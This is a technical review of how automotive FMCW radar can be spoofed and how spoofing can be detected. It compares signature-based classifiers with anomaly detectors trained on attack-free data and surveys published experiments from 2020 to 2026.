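# Detecting spoofed automotive radar signals by modelling expected behaviour

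## How automotive radar works and what spoofing does to it

Automotive radar measures the distance, relative speed and direction of objects around a car by sending out radio waves and analysing their echoes. Carmakers use it for adaptive cruise control, automatic emergency braking, blind-spot warning and lane-change assistance, partly because it keeps working in fog and darkness, conditions that impair cameras or lidar (a sensor that uses laser light). Radar has no built-in way of verifying the source of an incoming signal. An attacker can therefore spoof it, which means sending false signals that make it report a nonexistent car, miss a real one or report one in the wrong place.

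Detectors can catch spoofing in two broad ways. A signature-based detector looks for patterns of known attacks, using rules written by engineers or learned from labelled examples. The other kind uses a model of what the sensor should report when nobody is attacking it, and raises an alarm when a measurement differs too much from what the model expects. This expected-behaviour model can be based on physics, attack-free recordings or both, and is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to have seen the attack before. How well it can work depends on how tightly physics constrains the relationships between a radar's measurements, and how closely a false signal can reproduce those relationships.

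### From chirp to tracked object

Cars usually use frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar. Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, compare it with older designs. A pulse radar alternates between sending and listening, which leaves gaps in its measurements. A radar that transmits continuously on one fixed frequency can measure speed but not distance. An FMCW radar measures both by transmitting a signal whose frequency rises steadily. Current automotive models operate between 76 and 81 GHz.

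One sweep of the frequency is a chirp. Call its slope S, the rate at which the frequency rises. An echo from an object at distance R returns after a delay of 2R/c, where c is the speed of light, and by then the outgoing signal has climbed to a higher frequency. The radar mixes the two signals and obtains a tone at the difference between their frequencies. Both signals climb at the same rate, so for a stationary object the difference stays constant for as long as they overlap. This is the beat frequency:

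f = 2SR/c

The radar measures the frequency of a tone, which is higher for more distant objects, so it doesn't have to time a very short delay directly.

The test car's radar in *Who is in Control?* (Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) swept through a bandwidth of 300 MHz with a slope of 10 MHz per microsecond, so each chirp lasted 30 microseconds. If another car is 30 m away, the signal travels 60 m there and back, which takes 0.2 microseconds. In that time the outgoing frequency climbs by 2 MHz, which is the beat frequency. A car at 60 m would give a beat frequency of 4 MHz.

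Several objects produce several tones at once, and a Fourier transform, the standard calculation for splitting a signal into its frequencies, separates them. Two tones can be separated only if they differ by at least roughly one full cycle over the length of the chirp. For a 30-microsecond chirp, that is about 33 kHz, which corresponds to half a metre by the formula above. In general, the range resolution is c/2B, where B is the bandwidth. Two objects whose ranges differ by less than this merge into one peak unless they can be distinguished by speed or direction.

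Relative speed needs a finer measurement. On the same radar one chirp follows another every 33 microseconds, and in that interval a car closing at 10 m/s moves a third of a millimetre. The beat frequency hardly changes. But the wavelength is only about 4.8 mm, and the round trip has shortened by two thirds of a millimetre, so the phase of the tone (the point it has reached in its cycle) shifts by about 50 degrees. The radar sends a whole frame of chirps, 128 in this case, and a second Fourier transform, across the frame, picks out the steady shift from chirp to chirp. With λ for the wavelength, Δφ for the phase shift in radians and T for the time between chirps, the speed is

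v = λΔφ/(4πT)

Phase repeats after a full cycle, so the radar can measure speeds without ambiguity only up to λ/(4T), which here is about 36 m/s in either direction. The speed resolution is λ/(2NT) for N chirps, or a little under 0.6 m/s.

The radar also uses phase to find an object's direction, by comparing the echo's phase at different receiving antennas. If an object lies at an angle θ from straight ahead, its echo travels an extra distance of l sin θ to reach the farther of two antennas a distance l apart. This causes a phase difference, from which the radar calculates the angle. With antennas half a wavelength apart, an object 10 degrees off centre produces a phase difference of about 31 degrees. Real radars use more than two antennas, which lets them separate objects that share the same distance and speed.

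The two Fourier transforms together yield the range-Doppler map, a grid showing how much echo energy the radar received at each distance and relative speed. A car ahead appears as a bright patch. So do crash barriers and road signs, and there is noise everywhere. To decide which cells hold objects the radar compares each with a detection threshold, which it usually computes afresh for every cell because the background varies so much across the map. In the commonest method it averages the energy in the surrounding cells, leaving out the immediate neighbours because a strong echo spills into them, and multiplies the result by a fixed factor. Engineers choose the factor to hold constant the probability of mistaking noise for an object, hence the name constant false alarm rate detection. (Those false alarms are phantom objects made of noise. They have nothing to do with the false alarms of a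 spoofing detector.)

With this method, extra energy in the cells around a real car raises the local detection threshold, so the car can go undetected even though its own echo is as strong as before. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) notes that the averaging method detects far less reliably in heavy clutter or when two objects are close together. A variant that ranks the surrounding cells and uses one value from the ranking works better when a few of those cells are strong.

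The radar then groups neighbouring detections that seem to belong to one object. Combined with direction, the detections form a point cloud, a set of positions in space that other software can use (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*).

The last step is tracking objects from frame to frame. Baidu Apollo, the open-source driving software that Sun and colleagues used in their experiments, first discards objects outside the car's path. It tracks the rest with a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object should be next and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. A detection updates the track it fits, or starts a new one if it fits none. The planning software uses the tracked obstacles when choosing a path.

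The radar can calculate an object's relative speed both from the phase shift within one frame and from the change in distance between frames. For a real object, the two speeds match. The same car also returns a weaker echo from farther away. An expected-behaviour model uses regularities like these.

### Spoofing, jamming and accidental interference

*mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes spoofing from jamming by their effect on the victim radar. Jamming floods the radar with noise until it stops working normally, which the radar can easily detect. Spoofing leaves the radar apparently working but reporting a false scene. Attacks that hide objects are harder to classify. *SoK*, a 2025 review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, classifies missed objects as jamming because hiding an object takes strong interfering signals. But if the radar still reports a plausible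 scene with one car missing, the driving software has no more warning than it would with a false object, so it makes sense to count that attack as spoofing.

Radars on other cars can also cause interference by accident, without any attack. According to Hunt and colleagues, this interference weakens the detection of real objects, creates false peaks in the range-Doppler map, and sometimes makes the radar lose an object completely. The problem grows with the number of radars on the road. In 2018 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, presented a study of radar congestion that predicted a significant impact on existing systems. The study estimated that giving forward-facing and rear-facing radars separate parts of the band could cut interference between them by 60 to 80 decibels, a factor of at least a million, but manufacturers would have to agree on the division. A spoofing detector will encounter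 accidental interference in normal driving, along with ghost targets, which are misplaced objects produced by natural indirect reflections. If it treats every anomaly as an attack, it will raise alarms in heavy traffic.

Hunt and colleagues classify spoofing by whether it adds, removes or moves an object. An added object can make a car brake or swerve unnecessarily. A removed object can leave the car driving towards an obstacle that its radar no longer detects. A moved object still appears, but with the wrong distance, speed or direction, so a car ahead may seem to be pulling away or to be in the next lane. To the victim radar, moving an object is often equivalent to removing it from one place and adding it in another.

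### The demonstrations from 2020 to 2026

Before 2020, researchers had mostly added false objects in simulation or through a cable connecting the attacking equipment to the radar. Sun and colleagues did early work on how an autonomous car would respond to such objects. They fitted a radar to the roof of a Lincoln MKZ, drove the car around an open car park at about 10 mph (16 km/h), and fed the spoofed radar output into the Baidu Apollo driving software.

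A false obstacle 13 m ahead made the software keep the car standing after the traffic light had turned green. When the obstacle was more than 15 m away and a second lane was free, the software drove round it instead. In a scenario where the car was doing 50 km/h, a false obstacle appearing 27 m ahead, less than two seconds away, made the software choose emergency braking. A false obstacle approaching from 40 m made it slow down and then change lane. The team also made the radar report a real vehicle about four metres to the side of its true position, outside the car's lane, and concluded that the car would have driven into the vehicle.

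Driving software made these decisions, but no car braked on a road because of them, and the higher speeds occurred only in the software scenarios. The radar also operated near 60 GHz, outside the band that car radars use. Still, each step the team tested between false echo and dangerous decision worked, and of the car-radar demonstrations described here, this one provides the most evidence about the effect on a vehicle. The team also tested two defences.

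In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) identified a flaw in the attack by Sun and colleagues, which imitated movement by changing the false distance from one frame to the next. They objected that the speed from the phase shift would disagree with the speed from the changing distance, so the radar could expose the attack with a simple comparison. In their own laboratory test, the two speeds agreed. The victim radar reported a vehicle 60 m ahead making an emergency stop, with the distance falling to zero in about 3.5 seconds at a steady deceleration of 10 m/s². In a second scenario, it reported the vehicle accelerating away at the same rate. They ran each scenario 15 times, and the measured curves matched the intended ones to within the error range.

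The experiment was far from road conditions, with two radios joined by a cable, no vehicle, and a frequency that was a small fraction of what cars use. It still establishes that checking whether distance and speed agree will catch careless spoofing but can miss careful spoofing. Anyone building an expected-behaviour model has to assume that spoofed signals may pass simple physical checks.

In 2022, Ordean and Garcia moved to the automotive band and attacked an automotive-grade 77 GHz radar over the air. From 4 m away, they made it report several false objects in different directions, some moving at under two centimetres per second. The real objects in front of the radar largely disappeared from its output, including a metal reflector of the kind engineers use as a strong test target. In one comparison, the radar showed many reflections before the attack and only the false objects during it.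 They did not test how a vehicle would respond, and results with such slow objects provide little evidence about traffic.

A year later Vennam and colleagues tested spoofing outdoors on a commercial radar mounted on a car. The radar operated at 24 GHz, a band the industry is leaving for 76 to 81 GHz. With the other vehicle a constant 30 m away, the radar showed a false change in distance alone, then in speed alone, then in both. In a test with the car moving, the researchers aimed to add 30 m to the distance and 2 m/s to the speed, and used lidar to record the true values. Over more than 400 data points, the median error was 1.8 per cent in distance and 2.7 per cent in speed. Some false distance readings exceeded 100 m. Echo strength also rose as the reported distance shrank, as it would for a real car, so a check on signal strength alone might have missed the attack.

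Vennam and colleagues could not falsify direction, so a car at 30 degrees stayed at 30 degrees whatever distance the radar reported. They also expected a high-resolution imaging radar, which picks up the shape of a vehicle, to show that the false detections did not come from a vehicle. A single false return can have the right distance, speed and strength but still lack the spread of reflections that a real car produces.

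Hunt and colleagues used one system to add, remove and move objects in a radar's output without knowing the radar's settings in advance. They claimed to be the first to remove objects from an FMCW radar's output, which overlooks Ordean and Garcia, but the tests by Hunt and colleagues were closer to traffic. With the victim radar stationary, a real vehicle drove away from it at about 9 m/s and vanished from its output at around 50 m. In a second run, the radar reported the departing vehicle as approaching. In another test, two cars drove forward at about 30 mph and 10 mph. The slower car carried the victim radar, which reported the faster car as approaching while it was pulling away. The faster car's true position reappeared when the attack ended.

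The victim in these experiments was a prototype radio that the team had built to behave like a radar, working at 1.5 GHz with a range resolution of about 6 m. The false objects missed their intended distance by 7.5 m on average. In simulations of a full-scale automotive radar, 90 per cent landed within 1.1 m of it. The team processed the victim's signals afterwards, so no vehicle could have reacted. Kingery (2024), in *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*, a news release from Duke University, describes these as tests on real-world radar systems in cars at roadway speeds. That overstates the paper's results, which include only one test with both cars moving, the victim at about 10 mph, and no tests on a production car radar.

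Some attacks use passive tags instead of a transmitter. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) reports that tags from the MetaWave project made objects appear or vanish from the output of radars in these frequency bands, with success rates above 90 per cent for angle, speed and range. It adds that such results often depend on good knowledge of the radar and on designing and placing the tag for a particular scene. *SoK* points out that active spoofing is limited too, because signals weaken with distance, which restricts how far away an attacker can be.

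None of the demonstrations combines a production radar in the 76 to 81 GHz band, ordinary traffic speeds and a car that responds by itself. The demonstrations and reviews cited here also don't document any malicious radar spoofing attack on a public road. Kingery wrote in January 2024 that a film-style attack, in which hijackers force a car into a ditch with a phantom vehicle, "remains firmly in the realm of science fiction". The lack of documented cases is only partly reassuring, because a driver whose car brakes for a false object would probably blame a faulty sensor, and few cars could distinguish an attack from a fault.

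The most recent result comes from a different sensor, indoor Wi-Fi, but bears directly on modelling expected behaviour. Wi-Fi sensing infers people's movements and breathing from how radio signals change as they cross a room. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) used a metasurface, a panel whose reflections a computer can control, to imitate recordings of genuine events so that the signal's various properties were consistent with one another. Three published methods for estimating breathing gave false results. In a harder setting, where the attackers could not observe the victim's measurements directly, a classifier trained only on genuine recordings still assigned the fakes to the intended activity 58 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

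Kortz and colleagues conclude from their definition of such a fake that if a false measurement matches a genuine one to within the sensor's own error, no method that looks only at that measurement can tell them apart. Their argument covers sensors in general, including radar, so it also applies to an expected-behaviour model that examines only the measurement. In their experiments, how hard it was to match a genuine measurement this closely depended on the noise in the victim's measurements and on how many quantities the attacker had to match at once. They also assumed that nothing else in the room was moving during the attack, which is seldom true around a car in traffic.

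## Why matching known attack patterns fails

Engineers can write the rules of a signature-based detector by hand after studying what a known attack does to the radar's output. For example, after a test like the one in which Sun and colleagues made a false obstacle appear suddenly, engineers might add a rule that raises an alarm whenever a strong object appears close ahead without having approached from farther away. They can also record the radar in ordinary driving and under attack, label the recordings, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The boundary it learns is usually too complicated to write down as a rule, but it still depends on the attacks in the recordings.

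An anomaly detector compares measurements with a model of expected behaviour. It calculates an anomaly score, which is how far a measurement departs from the model, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. One of the two defences that Sun and colleagues tested works this way, learning only from attack-free radar signals.

The difference is clearer in symbols. Let p₀(x) be the probability density of a measurement x in ordinary driving, which is high for common measurements and close to zero for those that hardly ever occur. Let p₁(x) be its density in the recorded attacks. An ideal classifier raises an alarm when

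p₁(x)/p₀(x) > k

where the constant k depends on how common attacks are and how costly each kind of mistake is. An anomaly detector has only p₀ to work with. In its simplest form, it raises an alarm when

p₀(x) < t

for some small t. Real detectors estimate these quantities from limited data, often without calculating a density at all.

A handwritten rule can be a simple model of expected behaviour rather than an attack signature. For example, Komissarov and Wool suggested comparing an object's two measured speeds. Because a real object's speeds should agree, this check would expose any false object whose speeds disagree, including one from an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

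### The argument from unrecorded attacks

The argument against relying on signatures has two premises. The first is that a classifier's recordings determine the boundary between ordinary and attacked signals only in the regions they cover. Elsewhere, the boundary depends on the learning method. In the formula above, p₀ and p₁ are both close to zero there, and the ratio of two tiny, badly estimated numbers can take almost any value. The second premise is that an attacker can choose a signal after the detector is finished and isn't limited to the attacks the defenders recorded. If both premises hold, a high detection rate on recorded attacks doesn't guarantee a high rate on others.

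These gaps are hard to fill because attack data is scarce. In *Analysis and Detection of RIS-based Spoofing in Integrated Sensing and Communication (ISAC)*, Shui, Chou and colleagues (2025) simulated a roadside station that uses one radio system both to exchange data with vehicles and to track them. (A RIS, or reconfigurable intelligent surface, is a kind of metasurface.) They point out that ordinary trajectories are easy to collect, because everything the station records without an attack counts as ordinary. Spoofed trajectories are rare, and it is hard to define in advance what an abnormal one would look like. Carmakers have much the same problem. Without documented spoofing attacks on public roads, they have to get their examples from laboratories and simulations, which only cover attacks that researchers have already thought of.

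A signature-based detector may still catch a new attack if the signal falls on the attack side of its decision boundary. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) reports that a satellite navigation detector trained on simple spoofing scenarios from TEXBAT, a collection of test recordings, generalised well to a more complex scenario missing from its training data. The detector was trained using meta-learning, which prepares a model to adapt to new tasks. But the paper adds that most existing work had failed to classify the complex scenario, so detectors can't be relied on to generalise this way.

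New attacks also tend to be variations on old ones. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025), a survey of mostly military radar work, describes attacks and defences evolving together while the principles behind the attacks generally stay the same. In its example, an attack makes the reported distance of a tracked object drift away from the true distance. The technology used to do this has changed several times, but the radar still reports the same kind of drift. A signature based on the effect should therefore last longer than one based on quirks of the attacker's equipment.

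An attacker may vary the attack on purpose. According to *AttackDeceiver*, which proposes an anti-spoofing system that changes a car radar's own transmission, defences against specific attacks may not work against an adversary who adapts to them.

### Unfamiliar signals and lookalikes

A signature-based detector can miss a new attack for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The spoofed signal may be unfamiliar, resembling neither the recorded attacks nor ordinary driving, so the classifier has to extrapolate and gets it wrong. Or it may be a lookalike, closely resembling the ordinary data that the classifier learned to accept.

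Unfamiliar signals and lookalikes need different remedies. An unfamiliar signal has a low p₀, so a good anomaly detector will catch it even when the classifier doesn't. A lookalike has a high p₀, so an anomaly detector that uses the same features as the classifier will also accept it, and replacing the classifier with that detector won't help.

A classifier of the usual design assigns every signal to one of its training classes, even a signal unlike anything in its training data. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) describes how this affects systems that recognise radio devices by small peculiarities of their signals. If all the classes are legitimate devices, the system identifies an intruder's device as the legitimate one it most resembles and lets the intruder in.

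When some of the classes are attacks, the mistake can be less serious, because a new attack misclassified as a known one still raises an alarm, but with the wrong label.

The usual remedy is open-set recognition, which adds "unknown" to the possible answers. In its simplest version, the system labels a signal "unknown" if the classifier's confidence in its best answer is below a threshold. This works only if unfamiliar signals make the classifier less confident.

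### How detectors handle unfamiliar signals

The most informative tests come from other uses of radio. In *IriSig-Spoof*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 5.17 million messages from the 66 Iridium communications satellites over 32 days, using an antenna on a university roof in Xi'an. They also transmitted imitation messages and received them in eight settings, ranging from an office with a clear line of sight to open ground at 25 m and 50 m. They trained classifiers on genuine messages plus imitations from one, two or three of the office settings, keeping the total amount of data the same, and tested each classifier in all eight settings.

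The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine message. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers trained on one or two settings were nearly perfect in those settings, but much worse outdoors and where something blocked the direct path. In several cases AUROC fell below 0.5, which means that fakes tended to get less suspicious scores than genuine messages.

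The transmitter, the receiver and the method of generating messages stayed the same throughout. Guo and colleagues infer that the classifiers had learned the signal strength, obstacles and reflections in the offices rather than what distinguishes the fake transmitter from a satellite. In one respect this result is worse for signatures than a failure on a new kind of attack, because the classifiers failed to recognise an attack already in their training data once it was moved somewhere else. A car's surroundings change all the time, so a radar classifier trained in a few places could fail in the same way.

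Training on more varied examples solved much of the problem. When the training data included a third office setting, AUROC was consistently high in the remaining settings, indoors and outdoors. Standard corrections to the signal's amplitude, frequency and phase had not achieved this. The study used only one transmitter, so it is unclear whether training in varied surroundings would also help against an attacker with different equipment.

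Guo and colleagues also trained a model on genuine messages alone. It learned to recognise the individual satellites and flagged any message that matched none of them well. Its AUROC was close to 0.97 in every setting and no longer collapsed outdoors. With a threshold that rejected about 5 per cent of genuine messages, the model caught about 86 per cent of the fakes. With a stricter threshold that rejected 1 per cent, it caught only 52 to 59 per cent, with the lowest figure at 50 m outdoors.

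Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *CITADEL*, tested a detector on attacks that were new to it, though the attacks jammed Wi-Fi sensors rather than spoofing them. In a small laboratory set up to resemble a factory floor, they recorded ordinary traffic and 18 known jamming scenarios, and held back 15 others that differed in timing or waveform. The new scenarios produced about 185,000 measurement windows, each covering 32 consecutive data packets.

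One part of the system, a classifier, labelled each window as ordinary or as one of three known types of jamming. Low confidence was a poor sign of an unknown attack, flagging only 8.4 per cent of the windows from the new scenarios. The classifier was typically more confident about new jamming than about ordinary windows that had looked suspicious enough to reach it.

Another part of the system did much better, flagging 94.1 per cent of the new windows. It compressed and rebuilt each window using models trained on familiar data, then compared the classifier's answers for the original and rebuilt versions. Rebuilding barely changes a familiar window, but it pulls an unfamiliar one towards familiar patterns, which shifts the classifier's answer. Bouferroum and colleagues then combined this comparison with the confidence score and a measure of distance from the known classes, which raised the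 detection rate to 97.1 per cent. The complete system had a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent.

Confidence worked better in the satellite study, where a score based on the classifier's uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.967 and caught 83 per cent of the outdoor fakes, close to the best of the alternatives. The choice of classes probably explains the difference. The satellite classifier had to pick one of 66 individual transmitters, and a fake did not clearly match any of them. New jamming has a lot in common with old jamming, so a classifier trained on types of jamming can confidently mistake a new type for a known one.

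Bouferroum and colleagues also obtained a result that favours signatures. A tiny neural network with 1,362 parameters, trained only on ordinary traffic and known attacks, screens each window before it reaches the classifier. It flagged every window in 14 of the 15 new scenarios and 97.5 per cent in the other, though it also flagged 8.6 per cent of ordinary windows. The new jamming was therefore easy to recognise as an attack but difficult to recognise as new. Jamming is hard to overlook because it has to add energy to the channel, but spoofing that produces a plausible scene may not be as easy to detect.

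### Tests on radar

The recent radar studies are closer to the subject, but they don't test a supervised detector on a type of attack absent from its training data. Chou, Shui and colleagues (2026), in *Green Learning-Based Signal-Level Detection of RIS Spoofing Attacks in Vehicular ISAC Systems*, returned to the simulated roadside station, where a malicious metasurface makes the station misjudge a vehicle's motion. They trained a classifier on labelled simulations, half of them spoofed. Against a surface with 32 reflecting elements, its detection rate was 99.09 per cent and its false alarm rate was 0.42 per cent.

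A classifier trained on a surface with 16 elements was 97.07 per cent accurate on a surface with 32 elements, but only 71.82 per cent accurate on one with 8. A classifier trained specifically on 8 elements did no better, at 71.69 per cent, so the low figure doesn't show a failure to generalise. A smaller surface sends back a fainter false echo, which is harder to detect whatever the training data. With 32 elements, specific training gave 99.33 per cent, so the unfamiliar size lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

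This is evidence that a signature can still detect an attack when its strength changes. But every surface used the same spoofing method, and a single attack model generated all the training and test data, so a different kind of attack could produce a very different result. The simulation also contained only one vehicle and one malicious surface, and detection is easier from a fixed station than from a radar that moves with a car.

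Le and Le (2025), in *SpoofTrackBench*, cover several kinds of attack but don't train a spoofing detector. Working with data from a drone-surveillance radar, they simulated a reported position that gradually drifts, a false object, and a position mirrored to the other side of an axis. They then measured how far each attack threw off two tracking methods. The average errors ranged from 66 to 77 m. The method that coped better with false objects coped worse with drift, so a result for one kind of spoofing was a poor guide to another, even for the same software. (The overall average that Le and Le report, 76.24 m, must be a mistake, since the averages for both methods are below 73 m.)

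Le and Le plan to train a classifier on labelled examples of the three attacks, which would make it a signature-based detector. Researchers could use the benchmark to test whether the classifier catches an attack left out of its training data.

### What an anomaly detector can do about lookalikes

Lookalikes are the main objection to anomaly detection, and the objection has an exact form. Suppose that measurements under attack have the density q(x). Then for every detector, of whatever design,

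detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ D(q, p₀)

where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that attacked and ordinary driving give to any one set of measurements. To see why, take the set of all measurements that trigger the alarm. The detection rate is the probability of this set under attack, and the false alarm rate is its probability in ordinary driving. The difference between them can't be more than the largest difference for any set.

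If spoofed measurements have the same distribution as ordinary ones, D is zero, and the detector flags spoofed measurements no more often than ordinary ones. If D is 0.3, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent catches at most 31 per cent of attacks. This limit applies to both anomaly detectors and classifiers, even a classifier trained on the attack it faces.

The formula extends Kortz and colleagues' argument about near-perfect matches to partial matches. They also distinguish between causing a system to reach the wrong conclusion, matching the features it calculates, and matching the measurement itself. Many lookalikes match only the features. For example, the false detections that Vennam and colleagues produced could be lookalikes to a detector that checks only distance, speed and signal strength, but not to one that uses a high-resolution imaging radar.

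Discarding information from a measurement cannot increase D, and adding information cannot reduce it. A model of expected behaviour therefore helps against lookalikes only if it uses information that the spoofed signal does not reproduce. This could be the object's history over earlier frames, the physics of how vehicles move, details of the radar's own transmission, or a camera image of the same scene.

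The formula describes the best possible detector, but a real one has to learn p₀ from a limited number of recordings. Each extra quantity it takes into account makes p₀ harder to learn.

Shui and colleagues provide evidence for both the objection and the reply. The spoofed trajectories in their simulation obeyed limits on acceleration and on jumps in position, so each step looked physically possible. They compared two anomaly detectors trained on 480 ordinary trajectories and no attacks, and tested them on 120 ordinary and 120 spoofed trajectories. The first compressed each trajectory into a short list of numbers and raised an alarm if the list was far from the typical ones. It recognised about 21 per cent of the spoofed trajectories. The second sorted trajectories into six groups, such as driving straight or changing lane once, and learned rules for how the trajectories in each group develop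 over time. It recognised about 74 per cent of the spoofed trajectories.

The better detector benefited from keeping information that the other lost in compression. It had no extra sensor or longer history, since both detectors started from the same trajectories. Drivers usually have an intention, such as moving to the next lane, and a series of steps may not reflect any intention even if each step is possible.

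The simulated attacker tried to satisfy the physical limits but did not account for these driving patterns. An attacker who knew about the patterns might be able to imitate them. The rules are also specific to the place where the detector learned them. For example, one rule requires a vehicle to stay on a particular side of a line from the 3rd to the 29th time step. Such a rule may suit a station that watches one stretch of road, but a radar on a moving car would need rules that hold anywhere.

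### What signatures do well

A signature-based detector can avoid false alarms from signals that are unusual but harmless. For example, a car's radar may receive a strange pattern of reflections as it passes a large metal structure. The pattern has a low p₀, so an anomaly detector may raise an alarm. If the pattern looks even less like the recorded attacks, the ratio p₁/p₀ is also low, and the signature-based classifier does not raise one. This is why signature-based detectors can have low false alarm rates, such as the 0.42 per cent that Chou and colleagues report. Even a rate that low can produce many false alarms when a sensor takes many measurements every second.

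This advantage depends on the harmless event looking different from the known attacks, and on the training data including enough examples for the classifier to learn the difference. In *CITADEL*, most of the small screening network's false alarms came from people moving around, which affects the channel in ways that partly resemble weak jamming.

Signatures can also help identify the cause of a problem. Calatrava and colleagues note that a detector may classify the type of attack as well as raise an alarm. In a car, this could help the driving software decide what to do. It can give more weight to the cameras if the radar is reporting false objects, or prompt the driver to clean the sensor if it is merely dirty. An anomaly score alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

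Engineers can also combine the approaches, as Bouferroum and colleagues did. Their system identified the type of jamming correctly in 83 to 100 per cent of windows from known attacks, depending on the type. It labelled nearly all the rest as unknown and passed none of them as ordinary traffic. Adding the "unknown" label meant that about 6.6 per cent of known attacks lost their correct name, but these still raised an alarm.

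## Learning what ordinary radar signals look like

An anomaly detector can rarely estimate the full density p₀ of ordinary measurements from attack-free recordings. Even a small range-Doppler map of 64 by 64 cells holds 4,096 numbers, and any set of recordings covers only a small fraction of their possible combinations. Most detectors therefore learn something simpler. Some learn a boundary that encloses the ordinary data. Others learn to compress and rebuild ordinary measurements, and treat any measurement they rebuild badly as unusual.

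Engineers call these one-class methods, because the training data contains only one class. *Autoencoder based physical layer authentication in a real indoor environment*, a study of recognising radio transmitters, argues that they also assess security more realistically, because knowing something about the attacker gives a detector "an indisputable advantage" that a real defender may not have.

### A boundary around ordinary data

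The one-class support vector machine judges a new measurement by its similarity to the training measurements. The usual measure of similarity between two measurements x and y is

K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them and γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical measurements have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity close to 0. The detector then calculates the decision function

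f(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) − ρ

The sum runs over the n training measurements x₁ to xₙ, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. If f(x) is negative, x is not similar enough to the ordinary data and the detector raises an alarm. The points where f(x) = 0 form the boundary, which can bend around the data or split into separate pieces.

Training chooses the weights that minimise

Σ Σ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ)

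on the conditions that they add up to 1 and that each lies between 0 and 1/(νn), where ν is a number the engineers choose. The double sum is small when the weight sits on measurements that are unlike one another, and these tend to lie at the edge of the data. Measurements well inside the boundary get no weight. Any training measurement outside it gets the maximum, 1/(νn), and because the weights add up to 1, at most νn measurements can be outside. With ν = 0.01 and 3,000 training signals, the boundary excludes no more than 30. Allowing a few exclusions keeps a single freak recording from stretching the boundary.

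Choosing γ is harder. If it is too large, the boundary shrinks to small regions around individual recordings, and new ordinary measurements fall outside. If it is too small, the boundary encloses a lot of empty space, where an attack could pass as ordinary. Ordinary recordings held back from training will show whether the boundary is too tight, but checking whether it is too loose requires examples of attacks.

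### The fingerprinting defence of Sun and colleagues

Sun and colleagues used a one-class support vector machine to detect changes that an attack makes to the statistics of the whole received signal. They called this defence fingerprinting, a term that normally means recognising a transmitter by small imperfections in its hardware. Recognising a radar transmitter this way is difficult because it is much simpler than a communication device and so has fewer peculiarities. The radar also receives the echoes of every object in view at once, together with any attacking signal.

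They started from the mixed signal, whose tones give the distances, and took 256 samples from each chirp. They then divided every sample r[n] by the root mean square of its chirp:

r′[n] = r[n] / √(Σ r[m]²/N)

Here N is 256 and the sum runs over all the samples in the chirp. This normalisation removes the signal's overall strength, which depends heavily on the path the signal travelled. From the result they calculated six statistics, which were the detector's only inputs for each chirp: the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of the magnitude, and the same three for the phase. Standard deviation measures how widely values spread, skewness how lopsided their distribution is, and kurtosis how much of the spread comes from extreme values.

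Sun and colleagues trained the detector on 3,000 signals without spoofing. They describe the test data as 3,000 signals under attack and report an accuracy of 98.9 per cent. That would mean about 2,967 alarms and 33 misses.

If the test contained only attacked signals, this accuracy is only a detection rate, and a detector that raised an alarm at every signal would score 100 per cent. Sun and colleagues also plotted the features in two dimensions, where attacked and attack-free signals form distinct groups, so a very high false alarm rate seems unlikely. But the plot can't show whether the rate is 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent. The difference matters because this radar sends 128 chirps in a frame. A false alarm rate of 1 per cent per chirp would produce more than one false alarm per frame on average, so a practical detector would have to combine many chirps before alerting anyone.

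The 2021 journal version by Sun and colleagues reports the same features, numbers of signals and 98.9 per cent figure. It adds a discussion of the attacking equipment but no false alarm rate.

The small amount of data is another weakness. If each signal was one chirp, as the description suggests, the radar could have sent all 3,000 training signals in about a tenth of a second. Sun and colleagues don't report how they spread the recordings over time or place. Recordings from a few moments in a car park would contain very little of what a radar receives in traffic.

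It is also unclear which features of the signal the detector relies on. Kurtosis, for example, is 1.5 for a single pure tone, such as one strong echo produces, 2.25 for two equally strong tones at unrelated frequencies, and close to 3 for many tones. A false object and a real car coming into view both add a tone, so either can raise the kurtosis. Sun and colleagues used a richer set of statistics, and an attacker's signal may differ from an echo in other ways. Still, a test would have to include ordinary signals with new, real objects to show that the detector responds to spoofing rather than to any new object.

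### Setting a threshold without attacks

Engineers can choose a false alarm rate before they have seen an attack. They hold back some attack-free recordings as validation data, calculate an anomaly score for each measurement, and rank the scores. If they set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile, 1 per cent of these scores exceed it, or 100 out of 10,000. The score of a new attack-free measurement from the same conditions is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has about a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

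With 10,000 independent scores, the actual false alarm rate will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the 1 per cent target, but with 100 it could easily be 2 or 3 per cent by chance. Successive radar frames resemble one another, so 10,000 frames from one drive are equivalent to far fewer independent scores. The target rate can be expected only on data similar to the validation data, and ordinary data drifts as roads, weather and equipment change.

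Some designers aim for no false alarms. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) describes a detector for attacks on a car's internal data network. Its threshold was the smallest value that gave no false alarms on 150 blocks of attack-free traffic, kept separate from the training and test data. Keeping the blocks separate was good practice, but 150 is a small number. A threshold with a true false alarm rate of 2 per cent would give no false alarms on 150 independent blocks about one time in 20.

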